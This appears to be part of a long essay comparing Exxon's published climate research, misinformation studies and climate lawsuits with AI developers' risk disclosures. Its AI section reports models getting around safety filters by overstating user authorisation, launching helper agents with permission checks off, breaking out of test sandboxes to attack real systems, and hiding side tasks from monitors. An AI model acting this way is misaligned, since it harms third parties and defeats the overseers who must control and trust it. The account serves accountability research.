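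*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence on doubt. The researchers first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science, and respondents found the claim that scientists disagree the most familiar and the most convincing. The researchers then recruited 2,167 people online and asked them what percentage of scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate, both before and after they read one or more messages. One message was a pie chart showing 97% agreement. Another was the text of a real petition disputing the danger, which claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed it.

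| What participants read | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral word puzzle | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| The chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| The chart, a short warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| The chart, a detailed warning, then the petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

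People who saw both the chart and the petition ended up with the same estimates they started with. If the two effects had simply added up, their estimates would have risen by about 11 points. The petition lowered estimates by 9 points by itself but cancelled a gain of nearly 20 when it followed the chart. The order may be partly responsible, since the petition always came last and people tend to remember what they have just read. Even so, the result gives little hope that an accurate message will win against a misleading one with equal exposure, and Exxon's papers had far less exposure than the advertisements.

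An advertorial might have less effect than the petition did. The researchers had chosen the most persuasive of the six arguments and removed the name of the group behind it, whereas readers of The New York Times could see that the message came from an oil company. The messages also had little effect on other beliefs, such as whether climate change was happening or how worrying it was. A replication with 792 participants, also titled *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, confirmed that the message about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement, but not that a warning protected them from the petition any better than that message did.

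News coverage that gives both sides equal weight seems to have a smaller effect. For *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) divided 714 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population in age, gender and income, into five groups. One group of 145 read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and others rejected it. Their average estimate of the share of climate scientists who agreed that humans were warming the planet was 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in a control group of 142 who did not read the article. A difference that large would arise by chance nearly 5% of the time.

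The article had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. The average score was 3.50 among those who read it and 3.55 in the control group, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between people). An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect, but it showed no sign of a large one. Participants who had read about the 97% agreement beforehand still estimated it at 86.1% on average after the balanced article. Perhaps their estimates stayed high because the article only implied that scientists were divided, while the petition disputed their agreement outright.

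These results need some caution. In 2021, Schmid-Petri and Bürger failed to replicate a companion experiment by Cook and colleagues on fake experts, though not the one on balanced news. All the measured changes are also short-term. Even in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, where Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden set out to study longer-lasting effects, only a week separated the accurate message from the misleading one. Readers of The New York Times saw Mobil's advertisements for decades. Repetition could have a much larger effect than a single exposure, or the effect could fade as people learned to skip the advertisements.

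### How newspapers reported the science

Most people would have heard about climate science from the news rather than from papers or advertisements. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including The New York Times. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to global warming. In 53% of the 340, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes could explain the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% emphasised doubt.

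In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of articles emphasised the human contribution, but balanced articles became common in 1990. The oil companies' advertising is unlikely to have caused this change, because most of the advertisements that took a position on the cause of warming ran in 1997 or later. The Boykoffs attribute it to journalists' habit of quoting both sides, a small group of vocal sceptics, and politics. Government officials overtook scientists as the most frequently quoted source in 1989 and 1990.

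Industry did try to keep the coverage balanced. The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan, as the Boykoffs describe it, had a media budget of $600,000 and measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Companies could also get into the news through press releases. Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, used plagiarism-detection software to search three national newspapers for text from nearly 1,800 climate press releases from 1985 to 2014, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Courthouse News' *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds* reports that the newspapers cited about 14% of the releases that opposed climate action and 7% of those that supported it. Opposing releases were relatively rare, and reporters may have been looking for someone to disagree. This gave companies that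 wanted to disagree free publicity. But a release can oppose a policy without disputing the science, so the figures do not measure coverage of false claims.

The Boykoffs drew a similar criticism. They also found that 78% of relevant articles were balanced about what governments should do, and they treated this as a failure to report scientists' agreement that mandatory action was needed. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts that false balance about the science was a problem but objects that what to do about warming is a separate question. Voters with different priorities can reasonably disagree about how much to pay to prevent warming, even if scientists can establish how much the planet will warm. This objection does not affect the 53% figure, which is the one that matters for judging whether the public heard what Exxon's scientists believed.

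McAllister and colleagues cite earlier work which found that US coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, while coverage in British newspapers did not. The journals that carried Exxon's papers were available in both countries, so reporters' access to the research can't explain the difference. National politics and press habits are more likely explanations.

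False balance later declined. McAllister and colleagues sampled coverage from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and judged 90% of the 2,662 relevant articles accurate, including 91% of those in The New York Times. They complain that people still cite the Boykoffs' 2004 study as if it described the present. The percentages in the two studies are not strictly comparable, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials and the Boykoffs did not. But that difference is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

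### What people believed, and what remains unknown

According to *Understanding and countering climate science denial* (Cook, 2017), only 12% of Americans in 2017 knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agreed about global warming. Cook and colleagues report that in surveys from around that time, the average estimate of the level of agreement was between 57% and 67%. ExxonMobil's advertisements had mostly stopped expressing doubt more than a decade before 2017, and The New York Times had been reporting the science accurately for about as long. The old messages may have left a lasting impression, or most people may never have read either the advertisements or the newspaper and may have picked up their doubts elsewhere.

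A poll from 2017 can't show what people believed before the advertising began. Inkstain objects to the Boykoffs' argument, saying surveys had repeatedly found that the American public accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Those surveys and the 2017 poll can both be right, since someone might believe in global warming and still wrongly think that a third of scientists don't.

Researchers have therefore measured only part of how an advertisement might delay policy. They have shown that one message can shift people's estimates of scientific agreement by several points within a single session. They infer that many such messages shifted public opinion for years, that politicians responded, and that governments cut emissions later than they otherwise would have. Each inference is plausible, but the evidence gets weaker with each one. Even when messages change beliefs, they may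 not change behaviour. In an experiment on 13,000 Americans that ScienceUpFirst summarises, messages in favour of climate action changed what people believed but not how much they donated to environmental causes.

To measure how the oil companies' advertising affected US policy, we would need to know what the policy would have been if only Exxon and Mobil had kept quiet. Coal companies, utilities and carmakers also had reasons to oppose emission limits, as did workers and drivers who feared higher costs. Some politicians promoted doubt for their own purposes. In a memo from the early 2000s, quoted by Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz observed that voters believed there was no scientific consensus. He advised his party to keep "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". With so many groups opposing limits, removing one might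 have changed very little, even if all of them together changed a great deal. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote in 1997 suggests that the Kyoto Protocol would have been in trouble even without the advertisements.

However, staff-driven transparency can fail to inform voters, whether or not informing them would have changed what Congress did. The evidence that voters did not learn what Exxon's scientists had found is fairly strong. The papers were hard to obtain and harder to understand, newspapers often presented the science as evenly disputed, and most Americans still underestimated scientists' agreement decades later.

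Publication did give specialists results they could check and build on, and it helped Kheshgi become a contributor to the IPCC's assessments, which many governments took seriously even when Washington did not. It also left a dated record, with named authors, that historians and later lawyers could compare with the company's advertisements. Supran and Oreskes found the papers in libraries, where ExxonMobil could not withdraw them.

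## What courts have made of Exxon's open scientific record

Plaintiffs can use Exxon's published research to prove that the company knew fossil fuels would warm the planet, but the company can also use it to argue that it hid nothing and that the public and governments could have known too. Courts have so far decided very little about whether Exxon or its successor misled the public. ExxonMobil won a trial in New York in 2019, but that case was about what it had told investors. In several suits about public deception, judges have dismissed claims because the plaintiffs sued too late or because federal law overrides state law.

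### How publication helps both sides

A company can be liable for failing to warn people that its product is dangerous. In *State of Delaware v. BP America Inc* (2024), a suit against ExxonMobil, other fossil fuel companies and the American Petroleum Institute, the Delaware Superior Court set out a three-part test for such claims. Published research could matter to each part.

| What the plaintiff must show | Whom published research helps |
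|---|---|
| The seller knew, or had reason to know, that the product was dangerous | The plaintiff, because the company's own scientists signed and dated their findings |
| The seller had no reason to believe that users would realise this | The company, because anyone could look the findings up |
| The seller did not take reasonable care to inform them | Either side, because publishing is a way of informing people but journals reach few customers |

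The defendants argued that, on Delaware's own account, the danger had been "open and obvious" for decades, so they had no duty to warn. Delaware replied that the companies had kept the danger from being obvious by spreading disinformation. The judge said it was too early to settle that dispute and let the claim proceed.

BP relied more directly on its own openness. It said that Delaware's own complaint described how BP had publicly acknowledged decades ago the risk of climate change and the link to fossil fuels. ExxonMobil would find this argument harder to make, because in 2004 it was still running advertisements that cast doubt on the link.

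Delaware also said the companies should have, among other things, shared their internal research with the public and other scientists, and refrained from distorting public debate. Exxon's papers are a partial defense on the first point, since other scientists could read them, but not on the second.

### The New York trial

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in October 2018 over how it accounted for the likely cost of future climate regulation. When an oil company decides whether to develop a field, it can include a proxy cost, an assumed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, to account for taxes or limits that governments might impose later. For example, a field that emits a million tonnes a year looks $20 million a year less profitable at $60 a tonne than at $40. The state accused ExxonMobil of trying to seem more prudent than it was by lying to shareholders about how it used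 these costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case* (2019).

Eighteen witnesses testified over 12 days. The state began with four fraud claims but dropped two, leaving one under the Martin Act and one other. Jones Day's *Court Rejects New York Attorney General's Hyperbolic Complaint* (2020), a law firm's account of the case, ranks the Act among the broadest state laws against securities fraud. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on the merits that December. He found no proof of any misstatement "that misled any reasonable investor", as the Associated Press's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* (2019) reports. He also found all the company's witnesses truthful, according to Inside Climate News' *Judge clears Exxon in investor fraud case over climate risk disclosure* (2019).

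But the trial did not test whether the company had misled the public about climate science. Ostrager wrote that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" (quoted in MPR News, *Exxon wins New York climate change case*, 2019). A company could give shareholders accurate figures on carbon costs and still mislead newspaper readers about the causes of warming.

Ostrager added that he did not intend to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change through its emissions. The Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, put the remark in the headline of its press release, *Ruling Does Not Absolve Exxon ‘From Responsibility For Contributing to Climate Change’* (2019). But the remark was about emissions and does not suggest that he thought the company had deceived anyone.

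ExxonMobil's side has also overstated the verdict. A month after the verdict, Anderson (2020) wrote to a federal appeals court on the company's behalf in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*, calling the case that had just been decided "the climate-change lawsuit" and saying the verdict had exonerated ExxonMobil.

### What the deception suits claim

States, cities and counties have more than two dozen pending suits accusing fossil fuel companies of deceiving the public. The plaintiffs generally argue that the companies knew their products would cause harmful warming and misled people about it, so people burned more fossil fuel than they otherwise would have. They say the extra emissions worsened the floods, storms or fires that they now have to pay for. Delaware's 2020 complaint accused the companies of "denialist campaigns", according to the State Impact Center's *Delaware AG Filed Lawsuit Against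 Fossil Fuel Companies Over Climate Deception* (2020).

The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that the deception increased fuel use, because researchers have not been able to measure how the advertising affected public policy. A consumer protection claim should be easier to prove. Delaware's Consumer Fraud Act forbids deception in selling or advertising goods "whether or not any person has in fact been misled". This helps the plaintiffs because there is much stronger evidence of what ExxonMobil said in its advertisements than of how many readers believed them.

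The companies have other defences to such a claim. The American Petroleum Institute told the Delaware court that its statements were comment on public issues, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than product advertising. ExxonMobil could say the same of its advertorials. The judge left this question for later because it depends on facts that nobody had yet presented. She also dismissed every claim of misrepresentation, with permission to redraft, because Delaware had not specified what each defendant had said. Delaware should be able to specify ExxonMobil's statements more easily than those of most defendants, since historians have already catalogued the company's advertisements by date.

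A Massachusetts judge was more receptive in 2021 and refused to dismiss the state's suit against ExxonMobil, according to the Delaware Superior Court. The suit accuses the company of misleading investors and customers, including by putting up signs at its filling stations without disclosing the danger to the climate.

### When the public could have known

Delaware plaintiffs have five years from the wrongful act to sue for consumer fraud, even if the victim knew nothing about it. Concealment by the defendant can pause that period, but only until the victim could reasonably have found out. Delaware said that the deception had begun in 1988 and that the companies had hidden it too well for the state to sue before 2020.

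The judge disagreed. She found that the public had known about the disputes over climate change, or had access to information about them, long before the deadline, and she dismissed the consumer fraud claim. The defendants had cited reports in The Washington Post and The New York Times about global warming and about deception by the oil and coal industries. They had also cited a well-publicised 2008 suit in which Kivalina, an Alaskan coastal village, made many of the same allegations. Delaware had sued almost exactly five years after Inside Climate News began publishing Exxon's internal papers, so the claim would have been roughly on time if the limitations period had started with that series.

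A federal district judge in Puerto Rico used similar reasoning in *Municipality of Bayamón v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2025). Thirty-seven municipalities had sued ExxonMobil and other companies over the hurricanes that devastated the island in September 2017, claiming that the companies had conspired to misrepresent the risks of their products. The municipalities' federal claims had a four-year limit, which ran from when they knew or should have known of their injury. They therefore had until September 2021 to sue, but did not sue until November 2022.

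The municipalities said that they had identified the companies responsible only in March 2022, from a Columbia University report on oil companies' emissions. The judge was unconvinced, partly because the report left out four of the companies they had sued. She found "overwhelming evidence of public knowledge", including:

- a 2017 news article that linked the hurricanes to climate change
- a 2013 report by Puerto Rico's own climate council, which warned about storms
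- news coverage of the Kivalina suit, which named several of the same companies
- an earlier suit by Mississippi residents, who blamed energy companies for making Hurricane Katrina worse

The alleged deception did not pause the deadline for suing either. For that, the municipalities had to show that they had tried diligently to uncover the facts and had failed because the companies concealed them. The judge held that even if the municipalities had believed misleading statements, they had seen or could have seen enough to be suspicious, and should have investigated. She did not examine whether the companies had deceived anyone.

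Judges can reasonably differ on whether the claims were timely, and a magistrate judge in the same case had recommended in February 2025 that they be treated as timely. The municipalities have appealed. The Climate Litigation Database's *Municipality of Bayamón v. Exxon Mobil Corp* lists briefs from both sides by August 2026 but no decision. The database's *Municipality of San Juan v. Exxon Mobil Corp* records that another judge dismissed a similar suit by San Juan on the same grounds.

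In both Delaware and Puerto Rico, the evidence that counted against the plaintiffs came mainly from newspapers, government reports and earlier lawsuits. Neither judge relied on Exxon's journal articles. ConocoPhillips, however, tried to use its own disclosures against the plaintiffs, arguing that one of its annual filings with securities regulators had put the Puerto Rico municipalities on notice. The municipalities replied that someone would first have to establish whether any municipal official had read it. The judge answered that they had cited no authority for treating this as relevant, because the issue was whether they should have known whom to sue.

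That reasoning makes sense for a filing deadline, because witnesses die, memories fade, and a government with lawyers can fairly be expected to investigate a suspicion. But staff-driven transparency has to meet a harder test, because a warning protects voters only if it reaches them and they believe it. A reader who saw both Exxon's advertisements and news of global warming might have known there was a dispute without knowing which side was right. In law, that may be enough to start the time limit for suing. A company could therefore publish its findings, spend years casting doubt on them, and later tell a court that the public had known all along.

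### Suncor v. Boulder County

The US Supreme Court may end most of these suits without considering the deception. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor for the cost of local damage from climate change. In 2025 Colorado's highest court let the suit proceed, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026.

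The main question is whether federal law preempts, or overrides, state law in this case. The companies argue that Boulder is really trying to regulate greenhouse gas emissions, which the Constitution and the Clean Air Act leave to the federal government. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for misconduct, including deception, and that the Act does not regulate how companies market fuel. It also argues that the Supreme Court should not hear the case yet, because the Colorado courts have not held a trial or reached a final judgment. *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments, though with evident sympathy for Boulder.

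The Trump administration supports the companies, which is awkward because its Environmental Protection Agency has repealed federal limits on greenhouse gases on the ground that the Clean Air Act does not authorise them. Drugmand notes that if the administration and the companies both win, there will be neither federal regulation nor a remedy under state law. Still, the companies' argument has some support in the courts. A federal appeals court accepted much of it in 2021 when it rejected New York City's suit, and the Delaware judge held that the Act bars claims for damage from emissions outside the state. Since Delaware produces very little of the world's carbon dioxide, that part of her ruling removed most of what the state could hope to recover.

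*Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the justices asked tough questions about the suit's future. *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026), published the same day, reports that they appeared to disagree about how to decide it. Justice Samuel Alito had recused himself, leaving eight justices to decide the case. If they split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand but will not bind courts in other states.

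The argument did not make clear how the court would rule. Other courts are waiting for its decision. For example, a judge suspended the Delaware case in June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Delaware v. BP America Inc*. A broad win for the companies would probably stop most of the pending suits. If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove that the companies deceived people and that the deception caused its losses.

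### Testimony and compelled documents

The lawsuits have so far produced more evidence than judgments. New York investigated Exxon for about four years and lost its case (Schwartz, 2019, *New York Loses Climate Change Fraud Case Against Exxon Mobil*). But reporters later saw summaries of the company records the state had obtained, and learned what Rex Tillerson and his staff had said about climate change in private. Exxon's scientists could not have published that, because they did not control those records and may never have seen most of them. Lawyers can also question executives under oath, which journalists and historians cannot.

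Plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal documents only if their case survives the first round of motions. The Puerto Rico suits ended before the municipalities could demand documents about the alleged deception. A company that persuades a judge that the public could have known may therefore also avoid disclosing its internal records.

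## What AI developers publish about the risks of their models

The most open AI developers publish much blunter accounts of their products' faults than Exxon's scientists did, often within weeks or months of finding them. Anthropic publishes the most, while reviewers have found OpenAI's and Google's reports less detailed. Company researchers also write about some risks far more than others, and outsiders can seldom tell what a company has withheld.

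### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic restricts Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted. After a short introduction, the card covers its topics in the order below.

| Part | Pages | Main contents |
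|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2–5 | Findings from every part |
| Catastrophic risks | 14–44 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harm from a misbehaving model |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Safeguards | 59–76 | Replies to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model when it acts by itself on a computer |
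| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Misbehaviour in tests and in use by Anthropic's staff |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Scores on coding, science and office work |

Anthropic put much of the bad news in the summary. On the summary's first page, the company reports that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admits some uncertainty about this.

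The next two pages describe misbehaviour. Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company and found rare cases in which the model got around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a software flaw to read files outside its test environment.

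The summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no sign of long-term deception or deliberate underperformance, but that result is less reassuring if the model is good at avoiding detection.

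Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, summarizes its findings in much the same order. The company gave the new model the same rating as Mythos 5.1 for its ability to help with weapons, and kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at low. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 had, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in the company's products, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested.

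Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), leads with a more flattering result, "the best scores of any model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be true, because a model can behave well on its own initiative and still be too willing to help a criminal. The announcement refers readers to the card for details, and the weaker result appears in the card's first few pages.

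Anthropic itself ran most of the tests for its September cards, or at least for the Mythos 5.1 card. Outside evaluations can be narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks to judge whether it would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. It drafted the summary of its work for the card, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR's work is therefore a partial check on what Anthropic reports about AI research, but not on its low rating of the risk from misalignment.

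### How the companies differ

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards at length, wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI does not produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic does. After reading two of Anthropic's cards, he found OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy". In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, mentioned many tests without giving their results. Anthropic's card for a competing model was 150 pages long, but he found several instances of the same fault in it.

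Redwood Research also found Google's card for Gemini 3.1 inadequate. These are only two critics judging particular releases, but their complaints are specific enough to check against the cards. The complaints suggest that what the public learns about a model depends a good deal on which company built it.

Length is a poor measure of candour, however. A developer can fill pages with routine scores, making one worrying result harder to notice. Mowshowitz (2026) had praised Anthropic's thoroughness, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he headed one part of his commentary on the company's November card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The heading was a harsh verdict on Anthropic's treatment of one of its main categories of risk.

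All of these cards, or at least Anthropic's, also leave out most of how the models work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Mythos 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Competitors would gain from such details, so Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold them. Without them, outsiders can observe a model's misbehaviour but have little chance of tracing it to its cause.

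System cards normally appear when a model goes on sale, but some risks begin earlier, when a company's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August with parts redacted, partly fills this gap. It covers Mythos 5 and a model that the company calls only "Model 2". The section on misalignment presents an argument in eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. Anthropic then lists reasons the argument might fail, such as that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or might recognise more often that they are being tested.

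Exxon did not publish a comparable annual estimate of how likely its oil products were to cause a disaster, with a list of ways the estimate might be wrong.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

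In these tests, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published on the day of the disclosure, reported that one model stopped its attack after determining that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

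Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and retracted part of the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

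The September assessment is based partly on experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the record of a test and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly, but something about pursuing the task seems to have distorted its reading.

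The researchers also reran the test behind the most reassuring detail in the July coverage, in which a model had stopped its attack after realising its mistake. The model continued the attack on most of the other attempts, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger they pose in the real world. However, Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same claim during the actual break-in.

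Several other findings were embarrassing to the company:

- Its checks before release had not warned it that misalignment this severe was present.
- It could not identify a single root cause in its training.
- One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

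Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and that the cyber safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not tried to hide what they did. These are the company's own conclusions, but it published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

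### Why nobody reported the incidents sooner

Staff-driven transparency works only if somebody at the company knows about the danger, and in this case it seems that nobody did for months. The fourth incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The others took place in evaluations that the company regularly runs before releasing a model, so it probably had the record of the Mythos 5 break-in on file when the model went on sale in June. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It corrected mislabelled charts and a wrongly described result within two days, but took seven weeks to report the most serious thing that Mythos 5 had done in testing.

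The company's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company had too many records for people to read, and as far as anyone can tell, the miss was not due to a lack of openness among the staff. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

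Finding all four again is encouraging, but it is a weak test. If the search missed a quarter of such incidents at random, it would still find all four about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). It also relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models, and Anthropic's experiments had shown that a model's stated reasoning could mislead a monitor. Exxon's researchers could read their own forecasts, but AI companies increasingly depend on automated searches to study the risk, which is the first of the four steps towards an informed public. Those searches may fail without anyone noticing.

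Much of the pressure to disclose also came from outsiders. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's first review. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on separate tests in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The incident was therefore already public when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October with further analysis, alongside an independent report. Conscientious staff may well have pushed for this full account, but pressure from competitors and regulators explains the sequence of events at least as well.

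OpenAI's publications have become more detailed too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs this training with no live internet connection and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Disclosing the pause is a fairly damaging admission, because it tells customers and competitors that OpenAI lost control of something, if only briefly. But the publication mostly describes new precautions, which are easier to publish than a detailed study of what went wrong.

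Some self-critical research is about the methods companies use to make their models safe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The main result was hopeful, but the study also means that a developer could raise a safety score without making its model much safer. In December Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote more bluntly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A customer who had read only about Claude's excellent audit scores would probably want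 to know this.

### Which risks company researchers study

Individual publications cannot show what a company's researchers leave out. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these omissions by collecting 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used an AI model to sort the papers by subject and divided credit for joint work by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI researchers among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

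Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities, and safety made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies' work concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found far less on what happens once people use the products, including effects on patients, investors and voters.

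They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words related to eight risky subjects or settings. The counts below are theirs. The rates in brackets, per 1,000 papers, are calculated from their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (14.8) | 9 (5.9) |
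| Misinformation | 53 (14.8) | 8 (5.2) |
| Finance | 36 (10.1) | 9 (5.9) |
| Accuracy | 28 (7.8) | 24 (15.7) |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 (4.5) | 6 (3.9) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (4.5) | 5 (3.3) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (4.2) | 7 (4.6) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.8) | 2 (1.3) |

Together these subjects account for about 4% of company papers, which Strauss and colleagues call severe neglect. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%. The companies wrote proportionally much less than the universities about medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much about accuracy, which includes the tendency of models to make things up. The two groups wrote about influence on behaviour at nearly equal rates. No paper in that category, from either group, covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

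The keyword search is crude. A paper that mentions finance may be about using AI to analyse shares, and only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The study also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1, published after the study ended, covered suicide and self-harm, political bias, influence campaigns and factual errors. So companies publish more on some of these subjects than the table implies. However, tests before release can't show how using a model for months affects millions of people, and usually only the developer has the records that could.

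Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives, since companies have reason to avoid research that might expose them to lawsuits or put customers off. They also blame a school of thought, influential among AI researchers, that treats the possible destruction of humanity as the most important risk. The counts do not separate these two causes, but commercial caution alone would not easily explain why a company publishes an estimate of the chance that its product will cause a catastrophe.

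The second explanation matters for staff-driven transparency. If researchers are free to publish on subjects they care about, and most of them care about catastrophic risks, the public will learn a great deal about those risks and less about misinformation or dependence on chatbots, even if the company suppresses nothing. Exxon's papers had a similar gap on the harm that warming would do, and there too it is unclear how much managers contributed to the gap.

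### What stays inside the companies

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies generally require their scientists to sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and to get approval before publishing. They argue that a company can mislead the public without falsifying anything, by approving favourable studies more readily than unfavourable ones. They cite Exxon as a company that chose not to disclose its climate findings, but Exxon did disclose its central results. This mistake leads them to treat suppression as the main danger, when a company can also publish its findings and then contradict them.

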